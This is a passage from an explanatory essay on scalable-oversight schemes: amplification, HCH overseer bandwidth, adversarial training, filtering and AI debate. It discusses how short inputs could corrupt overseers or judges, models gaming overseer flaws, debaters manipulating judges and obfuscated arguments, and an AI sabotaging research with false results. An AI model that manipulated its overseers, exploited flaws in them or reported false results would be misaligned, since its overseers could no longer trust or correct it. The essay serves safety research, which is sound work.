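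A scheme can become more capable as it grows without staying safe, or the reverse. For example, a group of translators who read whole documents might improve with every round until a single page turned the group against its user. If the translators read only single words, the group might stay harmless at any size but never translate well.

Ability also has two parts, which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Small views make both harder to achieve, because the group needs more copies to produce each training answer and the model learns from answers produced without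 the overseer's tacit skills. Hubinger thought performance would depend heavily on whether HCH is universal enough. If hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the trained system will lack them too.

Letting overseers see more at once doesn't guarantee ability either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that even high-bandwidth copies could reach every level of ability. He asked how a group that understood arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano hoped that experiments would settle the disagreement. Another critic pointed out that a group that only thinks may lack evidence, which is often much easier to collect from the world than to work out by reasoning.

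The table separates what people have claimed about each overseer from what anyone has shown.

| Overseer | Requirement | Claimed | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth | Ability keeps up | Plausible, because copies keep human skill; critics doubt that it reaches every level | Models with helpers beat a single reader on some long texts; people in ten-minute turns solved 4 of 40 puzzles |
| High-bandwidth | Safety survives growth | Unlikely after enough rounds, unless something else protects the system | AI text can out-persuade expert humans; nobody has produced an input that corrupts a careful reader |
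| Low-bandwidth | Ability keeps up | Yes, if the overseer is universal and can learn lost skills from outside | Models carried out a million steps of a known procedure; no such group has matched a full reader on open-ended work |
| Low-bandwidth | Safety survives growth | Plausible, perhaps with further measures | Nobody has tested it against attackers |

### The condition for success

Let U be the smallest view, in bits, at which an overseer is still universal, and let A be the smallest view that can contain an attack on one copy. A limit on reading can protect every copy without costing the group its universality only if

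U < A.

The designers can then set the limit anywhere from U up to, but not including, A. U and A are both thresholds. A copy that may read more can always choose to read less, so an overseer that is universal at one limit is universal at every higher one. An attack that fits within one limit also fits within every higher one. The condition is Christiano's requirement that k⁰ lie below kᴬ, restated for how much a copy reads instead of how complex the query is.

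In practice this is not enough, because a group can be universal but hopelessly slow. The scheme probably becomes competitive only at a view larger than U, and that view must also be smaller than A. Even then, the limit protects only individual copies, so it would not answer Langlois's objection that uncorrupted copies could together run a hostile program.

Researchers know very little about U. In one sense it is almost zero. A NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips, reads two bits and returns one, and enough of these gates, connected correctly, can carry out any computation. Copies of an overseer could do the same if someone told each copy what to ask and whom. U therefore depends on how much people prepare in advance and how well the copies can work out the rest. The experiments don't settle how large U is, because the models that solved the Towers of Hanoi managed with less than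 40 bits only after researchers supplied the procedure, and Ought's judges, who could read several hundred, might have done better with more training or a larger tree.

For A there are only Christiano's guesses, which put it somewhere between 27 and 100 bits.

Experiments can show that either threshold is low much more easily than that it is high. A group that succeeds at some limit proves that U is no higher than that limit, and an attack that works at some limit proves the same about A. The condition requires a low U and a high A, so the designers also need evidence that no attack exists below their limit. The only direct way to get this is to try every input. At the rate used for the lookup table, 400 people could try 10⁸ inputs in about a year. At 40 bits there are about 10¹² inputs, which would take more than four million people a year, and at 100 bits nobody could do it. Evidence that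 an overseer is universal at 27 bits would be much more useful than the same evidence for 60 bits, because people could check every 27-bit input.

As nobody knows either threshold, several proposals try to obtain ability and safety in some other way.

### A high-bandwidth group that builds the low-bandwidth overseer

Dai suggested combining the two overseers. Designers would first train a high-bandwidth system, then have it either write the core for reasoning that a low-bandwidth overseer needs or act as that overseer itself. Either version would help if the low-bandwidth scheme is sound but people aren't clever enough to set it up. The high-bandwidth system would take on much of the work that Saunders thought people had to finish before training could begin.

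Another participant asked how this would deal with attacks on the high-bandwidth group. A corrupted group could hide an attack in the overseer it designed, and the people inspecting the design would then read the attack. A defender suggested that the group might finish before it met an attack. For example, a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be safe and still large enough to produce a good design, even if a tree of 10²⁰ copies would be very likely to fail.

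Both requirements can be met at some group sizes. Suppose each copy reads something different and has a chance p = 10⁻¹⁷ of meeting an attack. The failure formula then gives about a 1 percent risk of at least one corruption among 10¹⁵ copies, but makes corruption practically certain among 10²⁰. In the earlier example where H always has two assistants, the group reaches 10¹⁵ humans after about 50 rounds and 10²⁰ after about 66. The designers would have to know to stop adding rounds before the risk grew too high.

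Testing could not show designers whether p is low enough. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 10⁻¹⁷, they would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ trials without a failure, 300 times the number of copies in the smaller group. If p were 10⁻¹⁴, the smaller group would meet ten attacks on average. The defence is consistent, but it depends on a value of p that designers would have to justify by argument.

Using the high-bandwidth system as the overseer gives up much of the advantage. Suppose a fresh group of 10¹⁵ copies answers each of 10⁸ possible inputs. If each group has a 1 percent chance of corruption, about a million answers will come from corrupted groups. Asking once for a core exposes far fewer copies.

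People might also be able to check a core that they couldn't have written. If the core consists of short questions and answers, each inspector could read only a few entries, too few to contain a long attack. This would protect the inspectors better than the eventual users, because entries that each look harmless could together work against the user.

### Securing the trained model

Designers could instead accept that the overseer may be open to attack and concentrate on the model that people will use. Christiano's *Two guarantees* (2018) distinguishes good average performance on the inputs a system usually receives from a guarantee that it never does anything actively malicious on any input. Amplification with large views might provide the first, and special training for the worst case would provide the second. According to Saunders, Christiano considered low bandwidth the most likely way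 to secure the overseer. This approach might not need a secure overseer, because the model only has to stay harmless on strange inputs, for example by declining to answer.

Amplification needs very reliable models in any case. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler pointed out that even a perfect way of judging answers may be impractical while a system is in use, because it may require running the AI many times or consulting many people. The model then has to behave well without it.

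Ziegler and colleagues tried worst-case training on a narrow task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a model to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, had people search for examples that it missed, and trained it further on those examples. The time needed to find a new example then rose from 13 to 26 minutes for people with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes for people without it. The training roughly doubled the difficulty of an attack, the kind of gain Christiano wanted from every round of security amplification, but an attacker still needed less than an hour.

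Hubinger described two ways for the amplified group to take part in this training. The group can inspect the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the designers update the model that serves as the target for imitation. Or the inspection can become part of what the model learns from, which he called relaxed adversarial training. With a weight λ for the inspection, training then tries to reduce

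E‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖ + λ P(catastrophe).

The first term is the average difference between the model's answers and the group's. P(catastrophe) is the group's estimate of the chance that the model will do something catastrophic.

The inspector is Amp(M), whose members read as widely as before, so an attack that corrupts the group could lead it to approve a corrupted model. In an online discussion with Hubinger in 2019, a questioner raised a harder case in which nobody plans the attack. Training rewards any line of thought that earns a good evaluation, and one may do so only by triggering a flaw in the overseer. An inspector would then find no intention to deceive, because the model would have none.

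Hubinger expected such flaws to develop gradually, so a group that used an earlier model could find them in a later one. The designers could save a series of models and use binary search to find the last one for which oversight worked. With 1,024 saved models, this takes ten inspections, as long as oversight doesn't fail and then recover. The questioner doubted that improvement would always be gradual, since people sometimes improve things in leaps and future learning methods might do the same. Hubinger conceded that what an inspection should consist of was "still a very open question". He also noted in his overview that a model may become stronger than the group it imitates by compressing the group's work, and that it needs this compression to be competitive.

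Designers who choose worst-case training still have to decide how much each copy may read, and the material now includes the inside of a model as well as the user's documents. A large model contains billions of numbers, so the group must either read a great deal or pass most of it along through pointers.

### Filtering inputs and replacing the human

In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer would be nice if it worked, but seemed unlikely to be competitive. His questioner recalled that when Christiano last discussed the two kinds of overseer, he was still evenly split between them. Hubinger preferred to handle "weird hacky inputs" with something like filtered HCH, in which copies may read freely but a check tries to remove dangerous messages or corrupted copies.

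A filter makes successful attacks harder to find. If it stops 99 out of 100 attacks at random, an attacker has to find about 100 before one gets through, which adds about 6.6 bits to the search. A filter that lets only one in a million through would add about 20 bits. But the attacks that pass may have something in common, and an attacker who finds out what it is can produce more of them with little extra effort. The filter also removes harmless material. If it wrongly blocks one message in 1,000, a group that exchanges a million messages loses about 1,000, and some of these may contain the clause that the decision to sign depends on.

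Whatever filters the messages also has to read them, which raises the same difficulty as reviewing a corrupted copy's work. In another discussion, Dai asked how an automatic filter would distinguish someone trying to manipulate a friend's values from someone wanting a normal conversation about morality. He considered a filter that modelled what an uncompromised version of himself might write. Such a filter would need a good deal of knowledge about how an honest person changes their mind, which is close to the tacit knowledge that low-bandwidth schemes lack.

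A researcher whom Hubinger supervised later proposed filtering the group's outputs, with a separate system to analyse their risks. A commenter asked why this was better than telling the human overseers to be conservative. The researcher replied that the analysis would be separate from the group whose work it checked, but acknowledged that it might take a lot of resources. Such a filter can block a dangerous plan, but only after the copies have read whatever led to it.

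Hubinger also suggested replacing the human early. He thought people would be useful mainly until the model learned to split tasks properly. After that, Amp(M) could consist of the model consulting copies of itself. His overview describes a gradual version, in which the model takes the human's place for a fixed share of the calls, or more often when it is confident. This would greatly reduce the human time needed for a low-bandwidth scheme, whose small steps require many calls.

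It would also change what testers have to measure, because A would depend on the model's weaknesses. A thousand copies of a model, each testing one input per second, could test 10⁸ inputs in 28 hours. A million copies could test every 40-bit input in about 13 days, a task that would take more than four million people a full year. Testing every 100-bit input would still be far from feasible, and the testers would need a reliable way to recognise a bad response.

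Replacing the human is safe only if the model has learned what the designers intended. In a later discussion, a participant argued that a model isn't safe to amplify if the only assurance is that it seems to behave like a particular person, because it may have aims of its own. A small view would limit what such a model could read but would not improve its aims.

### Narrowing the view in stages

Designers don't have to decide at the start how much an overseer sees at once. Saunders thought that work on high-bandwidth oversight could lead to a low-bandwidth version. If people find a way to do a task in page-sized pieces, they may be able to split each piece again, first into sentences and then into words.

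A page of 500 words carries more than 2,000 bits even at Shannon's low rate for long passages. A sentence of 20 words carries between 90 and 240 bits, depending on how predictable the context makes it, and a single word carries about 12. Only the last stage, where each view is a single word, gets below Christiano's lower mark. A group that stopped at sentences would have views close to or above his upper mark, where he felt unsafe.

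The practical advantage is that designers can judge each stage against the one before it. They can give the same contracts to a group that reads pages and a group that reads sentences, and see where the answers get worse. If the sentence readers do equally well, the group has kept its ability on those tasks while each member sees less text at a time. If they do worse, the designers know which division caused the loss and can write better instructions for it.

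The losses could compound quickly. Repeatedly halving a 512-word page down to single words takes nine steps. If each step added a layer that kept 54 percent of the findings from the layer below, as Rong He estimated for chains of agents, only 0.4 percent would reach the top. Staged narrowing would therefore have to pass results along through pointers instead of repeated summaries.

The copies also see whole pages in the early stages, so an attack could corrupt the group before its views become narrow. A model trained on the group's answers might then carry the corruption into later stages. The risk may be limited because the early groups are small and meet fewer inputs. The designers could reduce it further by choosing the training material themselves and excluding documents from opponents until the views are narrow, but the narrow-view group would then have less practice on the documents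 it most needs to withstand.

Saunders argued that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too. This is reasonable for ability, but it doesn't follow for safety, because overseers who read whole pages might fail because of an attack that overseers who read only a few words would never see. Success with high-bandwidth oversight is a reason to try low-bandwidth oversight, but it doesn't show that it will work, because people may be able to split a task into pages only by relying on tacit skill that they lose when they split the pages into words.

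### Using high bandwidth for a limited time

Saunders also considered high-bandwidth oversight as a fallback in case no better method was ready. It would be used only on limited tasks and for a limited period, to gain time to prepare a method that scales. Alignment research is an obvious candidate for such a task, and Hubinger listed help with it among the ways a safe AI could reduce risk.

The failure formula gives a rough budget. If the designers accept a total risk ε, and each new page has a chance p of containing an attack, the group can read about

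N = ε/p

different pages. With a risk of 1 percent and p of one in a billion, this is ten million pages. A group of a million copies that each read one new page per task could complete ten tasks. If p is really one in ten million, the same ten tasks carry a 63 percent risk.

The designers would need to know p to set the limit, so Saunders thought methods for finding out how far the approach could scale before it failed would be very useful. Until such methods exist, the budget is credible only for work in which the group chooses its own reading. Owners of a useful system also have a strong reason to keep using it past the agreed limit.

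Limited use works best where an ordinary program can check the output, as with a mathematical proof, because corruption would then at worst waste the effort. With the contract, a corrupted group could do harm on its first task.

### Debate before a judge who reads little

Debate offers another way to keep a human's view small, because the debaters may read everything and show the judge only the relevant words.

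But training also gives the debaters an incentive to attack the judge, because it rewards winning and so strengthens whatever persuades the judge, honest or not. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) compares approaches by how likely the main system is to exploit the models that help to train or check it. The table below gives its ratings, which it describes as subjective.

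| Approach | Ability to exploit the helpers | Incentive to exploit them | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and related forms of oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Amplification that trains by imitation | High | Low | Medium |

The difference in incentive matters for bandwidth. In amplification by imitation, most inputs to a copy arise from ordinary work, so if only a few of the many possible inputs are attacks, they may never come up. A skilled debater, however, can choose the most effective message that fits within the judge's limit, so the judge must be safe on every input within that limit, including those nobody would normally write.

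The same concern applies if a model in an amplification scheme learns to earn the group's approval instead of copying its answers. Christiano still didn't want to rely only on imitation. According to a participant in an email discussion with him, he expected serious trouble once the group became too capable for the model to copy, because its closest copy might not be a good one.

Even a judge who cannot be manipulated may be unable to reach the right verdict. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can construct a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

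For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 parts, and claims for each part that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can show that the number isn't prime, using a fast test that doesn't find a factor. But it can't find the factor, so it doesn't know which claim to challenge. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false claim, and would then face the same difficulty inside that part.

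In this case the honest debater could teach the judge the fast test. The problem is serious for questions that have no such alternative. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because many sound arguments look the same. Showing the judge more of the argument wouldn't help, since someone who read all 1,000 claims would be no closer to finding the factor.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9 percent. The prover doesn't know where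 the factor is either, so it can't reliably tell which estimate is wrong or gain an advantage by challenging one.

The three researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. An important assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number is unstable because its conclusion depends on whether the estimates are 99.9 or 100 percent. Advice against signing a contract would be more stable if it rested on three separate clauses and didn't change when the adviser became slightly less sure of each. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

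The proof also assumes that the judge reliably answers the small questions. This assumption fails if a short message can corrupt the judge, however well the debaters are matched. Prover-estimator debate may reduce how much skill an honest debater needs, but it doesn't measure or raise A.

### What laboratories and institutes pursue

Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both worked on forms of debate in 2025. Google DeepMind calls its wider program amplified oversight. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. The aim is to reduce questions that are too hard for people to supervise directly to ones they can. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggested that researchers could model and correct for these errors.

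A critic objected that the program assumes alignment in too many places, especially if another AI serves as the judge. A defender replied that the rules are meant to make honesty a winning strategy, so the designers don't have to give the debaters honest goals. The defender conceded that the theorems often show only that honesty is one winning strategy, and that training may lead to a different one. If the judge is vulnerable to attack, manipulation could be such a strategy.

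*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. It covers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The safety case requires that the AI has become good at debate, that skill at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once deployed, and that the work can tolerate some errors. The last requirement is easier to meet if errors are occasional and independent than if they come from an attack, which could produce the same error in every debate that includes it.

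Neither program is built around a limit on how many bits the judge may read. The judge's task is small mainly because people can't follow all the details of work beyond their own ability. A 300-word debate carries about 1,350 bits at Shannon's rate for long passages, which is more than ten times Christiano's upper figure and, by his estimate, enough for an attack.
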